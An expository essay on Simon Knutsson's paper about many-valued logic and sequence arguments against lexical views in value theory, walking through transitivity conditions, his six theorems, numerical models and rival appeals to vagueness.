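# Simon Knutsson on many-valued logic and sequence arguments against lexical views of suffering

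## The lexical view, the argument against it, and the question Knutsson asks

Many people judge that a long enough period of torture is worse than any number of mild headaches. In value theory, the part of philosophy that studies what is good or bad and how goods and bads compare, this is a lexical view. On such a view, some amount of one bad is worse than any amount of another, or cannot be counterbalanced by any amount of some good. The name alludes to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word counts only if the first letters are the same.

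In an introductory essay on lexical views, Knutsson (2016) traces them back at least to Francis Hutcheson in the 18th century. Most early versions concern goods. W. D. Ross, for example, ranked virtue above any amount of pleasure. Versions about bads also matter in practice, for instance when a health service with a limited budget must choose between treating many patients with mild illnesses and a few with the worst conditions.

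The sequence argument is one of the most common objections to lexical views. It links a grave bad to a trivial one by small steps, so that a lexical view implies an implausible break somewhere between two nearly identical bads. In *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (2021), the philosopher Simon Knutsson asked whether the objection survives if statements about value can be partly true. Knutsson wrote the paper at Stockholm University. The journal *Synthese* received it on 17 January 2020, accepted it on 14 June 2021 and published it online, open access, on 13 September 2021 (volume 199, pages 10793 to 10825).

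### Inferiority, strong and weak

Knutsson works with one relation, inferiority. A bad b is inferior to a bad c exactly when, for some fixed number m, a collection of m b-objects is worse than every collection of c-objects, however large. So the inferior bad is the more serious one. A b-object could be one second of an experience at a given level of unpleasantness. Objects of the same type are alike in every respect that affects their value. The results are the same whether "worse" means that an outcome is worse or that something is worse for an individual.

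The number m is fixed first, and the number of c-objects can then grow without limit. Someone who thinks only that, for every number of headaches, some amount of torture would be worse does not thereby hold a lexical view, because the amount of torture might have to grow with the number of headaches.

This is the weak form of the view, in which some amount of the graver bad is worse than any amount of the lesser one. In the strong form, a single b-object, however brief, is worse than any number of c-objects. Someone can believe that a year of torture is worse than any number of headaches but doubt that a tenth of a second of torture is. James Griffin drew the same distinction for goods in 1986, calling the strong relation "trumping" and the weak one "discontinuity".

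However, Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proved for goods that the weak and strong forms coincide under a modest-looking assumption about wholes and parts. For bads, the assumption is that replacing a part of a whole with something at least as bad always gives a whole that is at least as bad. Suppose k headaches are at least as bad as one second of torture. If we replace each of m seconds of torture, one at a time, with k headaches, no replacement makes the whole less bad, so mk headaches are at least as bad as m seconds of torture. Since this holds for every m, no amount of torture is worse than every number of headaches. Anyone who accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one must therefore deny the assumption about parts or give up completeness or transitivity, which the proof also uses.

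For comparisons of bads with goods, the weak form of the lexical view is that some amount of a bad is so bad that a whole made of it and any amount of the good is still bad. Knutsson distinguishes a restricted version, on which some kinds of good cannot counterbalance the bad but others perhaps can, from an unrestricted version that covers all goods. One might hold a lexical view about bads compared with other bads but not about bads compared with goods, for example by thinking that torture is worse than any number of headaches but that enough happiness makes up for it. The 2021 paper is mainly about comparing bads with other bads, although Knutsson takes its points to be equally relevant to comparing goods with other goods and bads with goods.

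A lexical view does not require that anything be infinitely bad. Knutsson describes one way to model it, which records each scenario as a pair of numbers with the graver bad first. Two instances of torture and four of discomfort become (−2, −4), while one of torture and five of discomfort become (−1, −5). The first scenario is worse because −2 is lower than −1, and the second numbers don't affect the comparison. Another way keeps a single scale but lets each additional instance of a bad add less than the one before, so that the total approaches a ceiling. If the badness of enough torture exceeds the ceiling for headaches, torture is inferior to headaches even though all the numbers are finite.

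### The sequence argument

Knutsson takes as his model the classical version of the argument, which comes from Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, philosophers at Stockholm and Lund. They state it for goods, but it applies just as easily to bads. A sequence of bads might start with torture and run through a terrible disease, a less serious disease, a severe headache and a moderate headache to a mild one. A full sequence has many more members, enough to make any two neighbours very similar.

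The argument's two premises are that the relation "is at least as bad as" is complete and transitive. Completeness means that of any two items, at least one is at least as bad as the other. Transitivity means that if x is at least as bad as y, and y is at least as bad as z, then x is at least as bad as z. x is worse than y if x is at least as bad as y but y is not at least as bad as x. From these premises, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) proved in *Value Superiority* that if the first member of a finite sequence stands in the weak relation to the last, then some member stands in that relation to the next member.

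Three bads are enough to show why. Call them b1, b2 and b3, and suppose that b1 is inferior to b3.

1. By the definition, there is a number m such that m b1-objects are worse than any number of b3-objects.
2. Either b1 is inferior to b2 or it is not. If it is, there is a break between the first two neighbours and the proof is finished.
3. If it is not, then no number of b1-objects is worse than every number of b2-objects. In particular, there is a number k such that m b1-objects are not worse than k b2-objects.
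4. By completeness, k b2-objects are then at least as bad as m b1-objects.
5. Those m b1-objects are worse than any number of b3-objects. By transitivity, the k b2-objects are too.
6. So b2 is inferior to b3, and the break lies between the last two neighbours.

The same reasoning works for a longer row when applied to the first bad, the second and the last. Either the first is inferior to the second, or the second is inferior to the last. In the latter case, we can drop the first bad and start again from the second. The row shrinks by one each time, and if no break is found before only two bads remain, the break is between those two.

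The proof shows that there must be a break somewhere in the sequence, but not where. Opponents of lexical views then add the judgement that no such break is credible if the steps are small enough. If pains are graded by intensity from 100 down to 1, some number of pains at, say, intensity 62 would have to be worse than any number of pains at intensity 61, even if the milder pains went on for billions of years. If that is unbelievable, and we accept completeness and transitivity, we have to give up the belief that torture is inferior to mild headaches.

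Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about how bad a break is. Their *Millian Superiorities* (2005) sets out two readings of their theorem and leaves the choice to the reader because they could not agree on one. On one reading, superiority relations of this kind turn out on reflection not to hold. On the other, weak superiority is less drastic than it sounds and can hold between items that differ only slightly in value. Knutsson reports that Arrhenius finds a break between neighbours implausible and that Rabinowicz is not worried by it.

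A numerical example from their work, adapted here from goods to bads, gives some support to the relaxed attitude. Let single instances of three bads have badness 5, 3 and 2, and let each further instance of the same bad add half as much as the previous one. However many instances there are, the totals stay below 10, 6 and 4. One instance of the first bad, at 5, is worse than any number of the third, so the strong relation holds between the first and the third. It does not hold between neighbours, since three instances of the second bad total 5.25, more than one instance of the first, and three of the third total 3.5, more than one of the second. The weak relation does hold between neighbours, because two instances of the first bad total 7.5, above the second's ceiling of 6, and two of the second total 4.5, above the third's ceiling of 4. This is the weak break that the theorem requires, and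 it arises here simply because the bads have different ceilings.

The example is artificial, as its authors stress, and it does not settle the matter for pain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow that the better reading may vary with the subject. A break seems harmless if welfare consists of several different kinds of good, but counterintuitive if the items are pleasures that differ slightly in intensity. A row of pains graded by intensity looks much more like the second case. In a 2018 paper with Toby Handfield, Rabinowicz himself called a break between very similar harms "still counterintuitive", even if there is no fact about exactly where it falls. Henrik Andersson quotes the passage in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*.

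Another way to resist the argument is to drop completeness. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can then prove only that, for some neighbours, no amount of the second is worse than a certain amount of the first. This is easier to accept, since the two amounts may not be comparable. Erik Carlson objects that calling the steps marginal in value already begs the question against the lexical view. Knutsson answers, on Arrhenius's behalf, that one should then try to restate the argument with steps that are small in factual terms, though he doubts that this would save it. In the 2021 paper, Knutsson sets these disputes aside and assumes that a break between neighbours should be avoided.

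### Truth in degrees

The proof above relies on classical logic, in which every declarative sentence is either true or false, so at step 2 b1 is either inferior to b2 or not. A many-valued logic has more than two truth values. Such systems date back to the early 20th century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* lists vague words among their applications, since intermediate degrees of truth are one way to treat words with no precise limit, such as "old".

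The usual example is baldness. A man who is losing his hair does not become bald with the loss of any particular hair. If sentences have degrees of truth, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), each lost hair can make "Bob is bald" slightly truer. The philosopher Nicholas Smith suggests that if Bob is bald to degree 0.3, then the sentence is 0.3 true. This is different from a probability of 0.3. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance that Bob is bald may think that he either is or isn't and be unsure which, but the sentence can be 0.3 true even when everything about Bob's hair is known. Knutsson applies the idea to value. "This much pain is worse than that much" might also be true to a degree, and small changes in the pains might produce small changes in the degree. He leaves open what a degree of truth ultimately is.

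Knutsson asks whether the argument is valid, that is, whether the break between neighbours still follows from the premises once they are stated in many-valued terms. He makes some tentative remarks on whether the premises are plausible, but largely leaves that question to later work. He does not appeal to vagueness, as some earlier replies to sequence arguments do, and leaves open whether it plays any role. The formal work covers bads in general and is not specific to suffering, though pain is a natural example.

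The framework is standard. Its truth values are either finitely many and evenly spaced, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, or all the real numbers from 0 to 1. If 0 and 1 are the only values, the logic is classical. A model assigns a degree of truth to each comparison, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true to degree 1 in every model where all its premises are. Reasoning about the degrees is still classical, so a statement either has the degree 0.7 or does not.

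"For all" and "there is" also need many-valued meanings. A statement that something holds for all n gets the greatest lower bound of the degrees of its instances, the highest number that none of them falls below. A statement that there is an m for which something holds gets the least upper bound, the lowest number that none of them exceeds. Since "b is inferior to c" means that there is an m such that, for all n, m b-objects are worse than n c-objects, its truth degree is

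sup over m of ( inf over n of [ m b-objects are worse than n c-objects ] ),

where the square brackets stand for the truth degree of the statement inside them, "inf" for the greatest lower bound and "sup" for the least upper bound.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the degree of truth of "one b-object is worse than n c-objects" falls towards 0.4 as n grows, but never below it. Suppose also that this lower limit is 0.6 for two b-objects, 0.7 for four, 0.79 for forty, and in general 0.8 − 0.4/m for m b-objects. The lower limits rise towards 0.8 as m grows, so "b is inferior to c" is true to degree 0.8.

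No particular m reaches 0.8 in this case. If the floors rose towards 1 in the same way, "b is inferior to c" would be completely true even though "these are worse than any number of c-objects" would not be completely true for any number of b-objects. That can happen only with infinitely many truth values, because in a finite set the least upper bound is always one of the degrees reached. One of the paper's results depends on this difference between finite and infinite sets.

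Under the last condition, F, the truth degree of "x is worse than y" equals 1 minus the truth degree of "y is at least as bad as x". In Łukasiewicz logic, the best-studied many-valued system, the truth degree of a statement's negation is 1 minus that of the statement, so F amounts to reading "x is worse than y" as "y is not at least as bad as x". In the many-valued proofs, F has the role that completeness has at step 4 of the classical proof, where it allows the inference from "m b1-objects are not worse than k b2-objects" to "k b2-objects are at least as bad as m b1-objects". With F, if "m b1-objects are worse than k b2-objects" is true to degree 0.2, then "k b2-objects are at least as bad as m b1-objects" is true to degree 0.8.

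Knutsson also grants a critic of inferiority other versions of completeness, such as the requirement that the degrees of truth of "x is at least as bad as y" and "y is at least as bad as x" add up to at least 1. He does not grant a stronger version, on which one of the two must always be completely true, because it would rule out cases in which both are only partly true. Transitivity, the premise used at step 5, is harder to carry over to many-valued logic because it has many non-equivalent versions there. Whether the sequence argument is valid depends on which of them the critic may use.

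## What the proofs and models show

### Versions of transitivity

When the two comparisons that transitivity starts from can be partly true, a definition of transitivity must specify how true the third has to be, and logicians have proposed many such definitions. Li, Yao and Duan (2026), in *Measuring and aggregating ε-T-transitive fuzzy relations*, trace the variety to imprecise measurement in engineering and physics, where treating "indistinguishable from" as an ordinary transitive relation leads to paradox.

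Knutsson considers ten versions, T1 to T10. The first eight come from Dasgupta and Deb (2001), in *Factoring fuzzy transitivity*, a study of preferences that hold to a degree. Let p be the truth degree of "x is at least as bad as y", q that of "y is at least as bad as z", and r that of "x is at least as bad as z". Five versions matter most:

- Min-transitivity (T4): the conclusion is at least as true as the less true premise, so r ≥ min(p, q).
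- Product transitivity (T5): the conclusion is at least as true as the product of the premises, so r ≥ p × q.
- Sensitive transitivity (T6): if both premises are true to some degree above 0, so is the conclusion.
- Weak min-transitivity (T7): r ≥ min(p, q), but only when "x is at least as bad as y" is at least as true as its converse, and likewise for y and z.
- Δ-transitivity (T8): r ≥ p + q − 1.

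If p is 0.8 and q is 0.7, then r must be at least 0.7 under T4, 0.56 under T5 and 0.5 under T8. T6 requires only that r be above 0. T1, T2 and T3 are stronger than T4. When both premises are true to some degree, T2 requires r to be at least the higher of p and q (0.8 here), T3 at least some weighted average of them, and T1 at least p + q − pq (0.94). Knutsson sets T9 and T10 aside because they are exact equations, and T10 can give r a value above 1.

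T4, T5 and T8 all require r to be at least as high as the degree of "p and q", for some many-valued version of "and", a pattern Li and colleagues state in general form. In T8's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the falsity of "p and q" is the falsity of p plus the falsity of q, capped at 1. If one premise is 0.1 short of full truth and the other 0.2 short, the conclusion may be up to 0.3 short. T8 is therefore more lenient than T5, and over a long chain the shortfalls can add up to complete falsity.

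Each condition from T1 to T5 implies the next, and T5 implies both T6 and T8. T7 is T4 with a proviso. Every condition also has a restricted form, which applies only when x, y and z are amounts of three different types of bad.

### Six theorems

Knutsson's main results concern a finite sequence of bads. In the table, the sequence has a break to degree w if, for some bad, the statement that it is inferior to the next one is true to at least degree w. All six theorems assume condition F, which relates "worse than" to "at least as bad as".

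| Theorem | Transitivity condition | Number of truth values | Degree of "the first bad is inferior to the last" | Does a break between neighbours follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any of T1 to T5 | Any | 1 | Yes, to degree 1 |
| 2 | T6 | Finite | 1 | Yes, to degree 1 |
| 3 | T6 | Infinite | 1 | Not to degree 1 |
| 4 | Any of T1 to T4 | Any | Any w | Yes, to degree w |
| 5 | T5 and T6 | Five or more, or infinite | Some w from 3/4 up to, but not including, 1 | Not to degree w |
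| 6 | T7 and T8 | Four or more, or infinite | 1 | Not to degree 1 |

Theorems 1, 2 and 4 prove that a break follows from their premises, so they support a break only for someone who accepts those premises. They hold even if the critic of lexical views accepts only the restricted forms of transitivity.

Theorems 3, 5 and 6 rest on models. A model shows only that one can accept the premises and deny the break without contradiction, not that anyone should compare bads in that way. These three models also satisfy several further premises, so the break still does not follow if those premises are added to the argument. One is a version of completeness, which requires the degrees of "x is at least as bad as y" and "y is at least as bad as x" to sum to at least 1. Another is trichotomy, which requires the degrees of "x is worse than y", "y is worse than x" and "x and y are equally bad" to sum to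 exactly 1.

### Why product transitivity forces a break

Under T5, b1 cannot be inferior to b3 to degree 1 if b1 is inferior to b2, and b2 to b3, only to degree 0.8.

1. Since "b1 is inferior to b3" has degree 1, there is a number m such that "m b1-objects are worse than k b3-objects" is more than 0.99 true for every k.
2. Since "b1 is inferior to b2" has degree 0.8, there is, for that m, a number n such that "m b1-objects are worse than n b2-objects" is less than 0.9 true. (The bound is 0.9 because the degrees may come down towards 0.8 without reaching it.)
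3. For that n there is likewise a k such that "n b2-objects are worse than k b3-objects" is less than 0.9 true.
4. By F, "n b2-objects are at least as bad as m b1-objects" is more than 0.1 true, and so is "k b3-objects are at least as bad as n b2-objects".
5. By T5, "k b3-objects are at least as bad as m b1-objects" is then more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 true.
6. But by F and step 1, it is less than 0.01 true.

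The same contradiction arises whenever both neighbour degrees are below 1, because two positive numbers have a positive product and we can choose m to bring the third degree below that product. So one of the neighbour degrees must be 1. Longer sequences reduce to this case one bad at a time, as in the classical argument.

Step 5 yields nothing if the critic grants only T8, since 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 is negative, but the argument works at every degree if the critic grants T4. For example, if the end-to-end degree is 0.7, both neighbour degrees are 0.5 and the bound is 0.6 throughout, then the two comparisons in step 4 exceed 0.4. By T4 the third must also exceed 0.4, which contradicts the requirement that it be below 0.4. Under T5 the third need only exceed 0.16, so there is no contradiction, which is why Theorem 4 stops at T4.

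T6 distinguishes only between zero and positive degrees, but that is enough when there are finitely many truth values. In that case, for some m, "m b1-objects are worse than k b3-objects" is true to degree 1 for every k, so the converse comparison is true to degree 0. Suppose b2 is not inferior to b3 to degree 1. Then for every n, some number of b3-objects is at least as bad as n b2-objects to a positive degree. If those n b2-objects were at least as bad as m b1-objects to a positive degree, T6 would imply that some number of b3-objects is also at least as bad as m b1-objects to a positive degree, contradicting the degree of 0 above. So m b1-objects are worse than any number of b2-objects to degree 1, and the break lies between b1 and b2.

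With infinitely many truth values, there may be no such m. *Strict core fuzzy logics and quasi-witnessed models* (Cerami and Esteva, 2011) describes this as a quantified statement without a witness.

### The models

Theorem 3 relies on that gap. Its model has three bads, and "m b1-objects are worse than n b3-objects" has degree 1 − 1/(2m), whatever n is. That is 0.5 for one b1-object, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred, so "b1 is inferior to b3" has degree 1. Both neighbour degrees are 1/2. The converse comparison has degree 1/(2m), which never falls to 0, and T6 requires only that. T5 fails when m exceeds 2, because 1/2 × 1/2 is then greater than 1/(2m).

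In the five-valued model for Theorem 5, the end-to-end degree is 3/4 and both neighbour degrees are 1/2. The converse degrees are 1/2 for each pair of neighbours and 1/4 from end to end, so T5 just holds, because 1/2 × 1/2 equals 1/4. With four truth values, the corresponding converse degrees would be 2/3 and 1/3, and T5 would fail because 2/3 × 2/3 is more than 1/3.

Knutsson calculates that in a three-bad model of this kind with an end-to-end degree of 0.99, the neighbour degrees must be at least 0.9. A critic could call 0.9 nearly as hard to accept as a full break. Knutsson concedes that this might be a problem for inferiority, but replies that a sequence of three bads is unrealistically short.

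For Theorem 6, the end-to-end degree is 1 and the neighbour degrees can be any number between 1/2 and 1, such as 2/3. If the critic grants T8 but not T7, the neighbour degrees can also be exactly 1/2.

Truth degrees in these models mostly ignore how many instances of each bad there are. In the models for Theorems 3 and 5, a hundred b1-objects are not worse than one, to any degree. Knutsson agrees that this is counterintuitive, and in Appendix H builds a model that takes quantities into account. In it, m b1-objects are worse than n b3-objects to degree 1 if m is at least n. Otherwise the degree is

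1 − 0.3 × (1 + 1/(m + 1)) × √((n − m)/n).

One b1-object is worse than two b3-objects to degree 0.68, and worse than four to degree 0.61. As the number of b3-objects grows, the degree falls towards a lower limit of 0.55 without reaching it. For nine b1-objects the limit is 0.67, and as the number of b1-objects increases, the limit rises towards 0.7, which is therefore the degree of "b1 is inferior to b3". Comparisons between neighbours follow the same formula with 0.5 in place of 0.3, so their lower limits are 0.25 for one object and 0.45 for nine, and approach 0.5.

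In the model, it is true to some degree that a given amount of torture is worse than any number of mild headaches, and more torture makes this truer. The idea is not that each further headache adds less badness than the one before. Knutsson verifies that the model satisfies F, completeness and T8.

### Long sequences

Knutsson leaves to future research how low the neighbour degrees can go when the sequence is long, but the proof above gives a lower limit that he does not state in the paper.

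By F, each transitivity condition caps how true "worse than" can be across two steps. Suppose "x is worse than y" has degree s and "y is worse than z" has degree t. Then the degree of "x is worse than z" is at most the larger of s and t under T4, at most s + t − st under T5, and at most s + t under T8. (These are the many-valued versions of "or" that Li and colleagues pair with the three versions of "and".) Choosing n and then k, as in steps 2 and 3, carries the caps over to inferiority, and we can repeat this along the whole sequence. If the end-to-end degree is w, then:

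- under T4, some neighbour degree is at least w;
- under T5, if we subtract each neighbour degree from 1 and multiply the results, the product is at most 1 − w;
- under T8, the neighbour degrees sum to at least w.

For an end-to-end degree of 0.95 and equal steps, the lowest possible neighbour degrees are as follows.

| Bads in the sequence | T4 | T5 | T8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.776 | 0.475 |
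| 20 | 0.95 | 0.146 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

Critics of lexical views need long sequences to keep the steps small, but under T5 and T8 each added bad lowers the degree to which any break has to hold. With 20 bads under T5, even an end-to-end degree of 0.9999 requires neighbour degrees of only about 0.384. But if the end-to-end degree is exactly 1, the product must be 0, so some neighbour degree must be 1 however long the sequence is, which is Theorem 1.

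A simple model reaches the limit for T5. In it, each bad is inferior to the next to degree s, and to the bad d steps further down to degree 1 − (1 − s)^d. No amount of a lesser bad is worse, to any degree, than any amount of a graver one. With 20 bads and s at 0.146, the first is inferior to the last to degree 0.95, and to the bad ten steps down to degree 0.79. The model satisfies F, completeness and T5.

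T7 sets no such limit when the critic applies it only to "at least as bad as" and "worse than". Suppose b1 is worse than b3 to degree 1, b1 is worse than b2 and b2 is worse than b3 to degree 0.01 each, and no lesser bad is worse than a graver one to any degree. Because of its proviso, T7 then applies only when we move from graver bads to lesser ones or stay with the same bad, and it holds in those cases. Replacing 0.01 with 1/2 gives a model with three truth values, a case Knutsson leaves open for T7. The model fails if the critic also applies T7 to "equally bad" and adds trichotomy.

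The long model for T5 is not sensitive to quantity at all. In it, one instance of torture is worse than one instance of the next bad only to degree 0.146, although that comparison seems simply true. The model in Appendix H avoids this fault but violates T5, even in the restricted form. In that model, one b2-object is at least as bad as a hundred b3-objects to degree 0.25, and a hundred b3-objects are at least as bad as one b1-object to degree 0.45. T5 would then require one b2-object to be at least as bad as one b1-object to degree 0.11 or more, but the degree in the model is 0.

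The conflict does not depend on the formula. Assume restricted T5, F and completeness, and that any number of a graver bad is worse, to degree 1, than the same number of a lesser one. Suppose k b3-objects are at least as bad as m b1-objects to some degree above 0.

1. "m b2-objects are at least as bad as k b3-objects" must have degree 0. Otherwise m b2-objects would be at least as bad as m b1-objects to some positive degree.
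2. "m b1-objects are at least as bad as k b2-objects" must also have degree 0. Otherwise k b3-objects would be at least as bad as k b2-objects to some positive degree.
3. By completeness, k b2-objects are then at least as bad as m b1-objects to degree 1, and k b3-objects at least as bad as m b2-objects to degree 1.

If there is such a k for every m, both neighbour degrees are 0, and by T5 the end-to-end degree is also 0. If there is no such k for some m, the end-to-end degree is 1 and Theorem 1 applies. No degree between 0 and 1 is possible. The middle bad can be any member of the sequence, so the assumption about equal numbers need only cover cases such as comparing one day of torture with one day of severe headache, and one day of severe headache with one day of mild headache.

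So if a defender of the lexical view grants restricted T5 and retreats to saying that torture is inferior to mild headaches to degree 0.95, they must hold that some of these like-for-like comparisons are not completely true. For a defender who accepts that, or who grants only T8, it remains open how low the neighbour degrees can go in a long sequence whose comparisons vary with quantity in an intuitive way.

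## Testing the premises against cases, and the rival appeal to vagueness

### A case against the stronger conditions

Knutsson gives a simple case against the stronger transitivity conditions. It needs two very different bads. For illustration, let b1 be a day of backache and b2 a day of nausea. Neither seems clearly worse, so these two statements might each be true to degree 1/4 or more:

- 100 days of backache are at least as bad as 100 days of nausea.
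- 100 days of nausea are at least as bad as 101 days of backache.

By T4, "100 days of backache are at least as bad as 101 days of backache" is then also true to degree 1/4 or more. Under T5 it is true to degree 1/16 or more, and under T6 to some degree above 0. But its degree of truth should be 0, since backache is bad and 101 days contain more of it. T1, T2 and T3 also fail, because each implies T4.

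The trouble does not depend on the figure of 1/4. Suppose we compare 100 days of nausea with a growing number of days of backache. T6 implies that, for every number k, either the nausea is worse than k days of backache to degree 1, or k + 1 days of backache are worse than the nausea to degree 1. At most one number of days can then fall between the two verdicts. Knutsson does not draw this consequence, but it is serious, because degrees were meant to let such comparisons change gradually.

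T7 and T8 fare better. Given condition F, T8 requires here only that "101 days of backache are worse than the nausea" be at least as true as "100 days of backache are at least as bad as the nausea", which seems right. T7 holds here as long as the extra day makes at least a slight difference to how the backache compares with the nausea.

### Restricting transitivity to different bads

A critic of lexical views can reply that the restricted conditions, which apply only to three different types of bad, are enough because the sequence argument never requires comparing backache with backache.

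Knutsson thinks T1 to T4 remain doubtful even when restricted. Suppose "m b1-objects are at least as bad as n b2-objects" and "n b2-objects are at least as bad as k b3-objects" are both true to degree 0.3. Restricted T4 then requires "m b1-objects are at least as bad as k b3-objects" to be true to at least degree 0.3. But if the first two comparisons are each close to false, the third could be even closer to false. Restricted T5 allows for this, since it requires only degree 0.09. Knutsson calls such verdicts a matter of intuition. Economists who study preferences that hold to a degree have also disagreed about T4. He reports that Kaushik Basu wanted to replace T4 with something close to the stronger T3, while others found T4 too restrictive and proposed the weaker T7.

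That leaves T7 and T8, with or without the restriction, and the restricted forms of T5 and T6. Knutsson thinks restricted T5 is the most promising of these for the critic, because it implies a full break between neighbours whenever the first bad is inferior to the last to degree 1, but he says the critic would have to argue for it at length. A search found no direct replies to his paper.

Knutsson credits Magnus Vinding with one objection to restricted T5, which is that the restriction is ad hoc. If partly true comparisons pass on some of their truth along a chain, it is odd that they stop doing so when the chain returns to the bad it started from.

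The objection is stronger if the 101 days are of a slightly milder backache, with the difference so small that they are still clearly worse than 100 days of the original. The comparisons with nausea hardly change, so each can still be true to degree 1/4 or more. All three bads are now of different types, and restricted T5 implies that 100 days of the original backache are at least as bad as 101 days of the milder one to degree 1/16 or more. That degree should again be 0. Critics would have difficulty denying this, since their own argument assumes that a slightly milder but longer pain is worse.

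They could narrow the premise further. The proof in the previous section uses T5 only in one direction, from the least serious of three bads through the middle one to the most serious, and the nausea case does not have that form. But if they restrict T5 to exactly the steps used in one proof, they need an independent reason to accept the restricted version.

### What the degrees mean, and two kinds of "and"

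Judging that 1/16 is too high for some comparison requires some idea of what "true to degree 1/16" means. Knutsson grants that intuitions about transitivity may have to wait for a clearer account of this. He mentions two candidates. On the first, the relation of being worse holds to a greater or lesser extent, as baldness does. On the second, proposed by the logician Jeff Paris, the degree a person gives a sentence is how easily they can accept it.

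The theorems hold whichever account is right, because they concern only which degrees can occur together. But the plausibility of their premises depends on the account. On Paris's reading, T5 requires the ease of accepting a conclusion to be at least the product of the ease of accepting each premise, and nothing in the reading explains why these degrees of ease should be multiplied.

Another doubt concerns many-valued logic in general. Suppose "Ann is bald" is half true. Then "Ann is not bald" is half true too. If an "and" sentence is only as true as its least true part, "Ann is bald and Ann is not bald" is also half true, although a contradiction should presumably be completely false.

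The strong "and" behind T8 adds up shortfalls from full truth, so it makes the contradiction completely false. But if "Bob is bald" is also half true, the strong "and" makes "Ann is bald and Bob is bald" completely false too, which seems too low a degree of truth.

Knutsson's main reply is that the English word "and" has two readings, a strong one that suits contradictions and another that suits cases like Ann and Bob. Christian Fermüller has suggested the same about contradictions, and Francesco Paoli argues more generally that classical logic conflates two kinds of "and" that a many-valued logic can distinguish.

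The reply is also relevant to the choice between T4 and T8, although Knutsson does not apply it there. In the backache case, the two starting statements cannot both be completely true, because if they were, 100 days of backache would be at least as bad as 101. Joining them with "and" therefore comes close to a contradiction, and according to the reply, "and" should be given its strong reading in such cases. So anyone who answers the objection about Ann this way has some reason to state transitivity as T8, which makes the sequence argument invalid.

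### Earlier appeals to vagueness

Earlier replies to sequence arguments appeal to vagueness. Qizilbash, in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, starts from an example of James Griffin's. Fifty years of life with the best Rembrandts and Vermeers might be less good than fifty-five years with slightly lesser paintings, and so on down to a very long life with only kitsch. Somewhere in this sequence the appreciation of beauty is lost, and no number of years of kitsch makes up for it. But "beauty" has borderline cases, so the loss need not happen at an exact point.

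Qizilbash also treats "a high quality of life" as vague. Some levels of well-being are definitely high, some are definitely not, and some in between are neither. Ruth Chang objects that we can settle borderline cases of "tall" by stipulating a cut-off, but it would be odd to settle a question of value that way. Qizilbash replies that people do sometimes settle questions in ethics and public policy by drawing a line, and gives abortion as the best-known example.

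Christopher Knapp applied the idea to pain in 2007. In Andersson's summary, Knapp holds that we should trade intensity against duration only when two pains differ in quantity and not in quality. On a scale from 600 (very intense) to 1 (very mild), it is indeterminate whether pains 301 and 300 are very intense or very mild. So it is also indeterminate whether they differ in quality, and whether a longer period of pain 300 is worse than a shorter period of pain 301.

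Larry Temkin, who uses sequence arguments to attack the transitivity of "better than", answers by comparing one year of pain 301 with five years of the same pain. Pain 301 is a borderline case, but the two experiences differ only in duration, not in quality. He adds that the difference between pains 301 and 300 is definitely small, and that this is enough for the usual trade-off to apply.

The example refutes the claim that a borderline pain makes every comparison involving it indeterminate, but Knapp doesn't need that claim. Whether a comparison is indeterminate depends on whether the boundary between two kinds of pain might lie between the two pains compared, and no boundary can separate pain 301 from itself. Andersson objects that Temkin's further point assumes what is in dispute, since two pains can be very similar in intensity and still fall on different sides of a boundary.

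### Thomas's "outdoes"

Derek Parfit and Stuart Rachels raise a more general objection to the appeal to vagueness. Vagueness explains what goes wrong in a sorites argument, in which each step is supposed to make no difference. An example is the argument that a heap remains a heap however many grains we take away, because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. In a sequence argument about pleasures, each step is supposed to make things better, so Parfit concludes that the faults of sorites arguments are irrelevant.

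Teruji Thomas answers with an example in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (2021). To "outdo" another, a pleasure must contain at least as much time in ecstasy and have a greater total intensity over its whole duration. The example uses a series of intensities that falls in tiny steps from ecstatic to barely noticeable. The sequence argument then runs as follows.

1. For any pleasure at one intensity, some pleasure at the next intensity down outdoes it. It only has to last long enough.
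2. "Outdoes" is transitive.
3. So for any ecstatic pleasure, some barely noticeable pleasure outdoes it.

The conclusion is absurd, because a barely noticeable pleasure is not ecstatic for any length of time. The first premise is at fault. Given two neighbouring intensities, a long enough pleasure at the lower one outdoes the given pleasure at the higher one unless the higher is ecstatic and the lower is not, in which case no pleasure at the lower one can. The premise is therefore true exactly when a tiny drop in intensity never turns an ecstatic pleasure into a non-ecstatic one, which is the premise of an ordinary sorites argument about the word "ecstatic".

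Yet the argument has the features that were supposed to distinguish sequence arguments. Nothing outdoes itself, so each step is a claim that there is a real difference, and each step trades a little intensity for a lot of time. An objection that relies only on these features must therefore be mistaken. Thomas does not claim that vagueness is the right answer to every sequence argument, or that "better than" means the same as "outdoes".

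The example is also weaker than a lexical view. No barely noticeable pleasure outdoes an ecstatic hour, but the ecstatic hour does not outdo an extremely long mild pleasure either, since the hour's total intensity is lower. Thomas points out that one can extend the relation to rank every pair, for instance by comparing time spent in ecstasy first and using total intensity to break ties.

### Nearly true premises

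To explain why the faulty premise is tempting, Thomas uses supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness based on precisifications, which are ways of making a word exact. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Suppose, to simplify, that there are 100 intensities and 99 equally weighted precisifications of "ecstatic", each with its cut-off at a different step. For any given step, the statement that the drop makes no difference fails on only one of the 99, so it is nearly true and easy to mistake for true. But the small errors at the 99 steps add up, leading from a true starting point to a conclusion that is false on every precisification.

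A degree of truth in this sense is the size of the set of precisifications on which a statement holds. Each precisification follows classical logic, so "Ann is bald and Ann is not bald" gets degree 0 without a second kind of "and". For the same reason, a break between neighbours exists on every precisification, and "there is a break somewhere" is completely true even if "the break is here" has a degree of only 1/99 at each possible location. In Knutsson's logic, "there is a break somewhere" gets the highest degree found at any location, which here would be 1/99.

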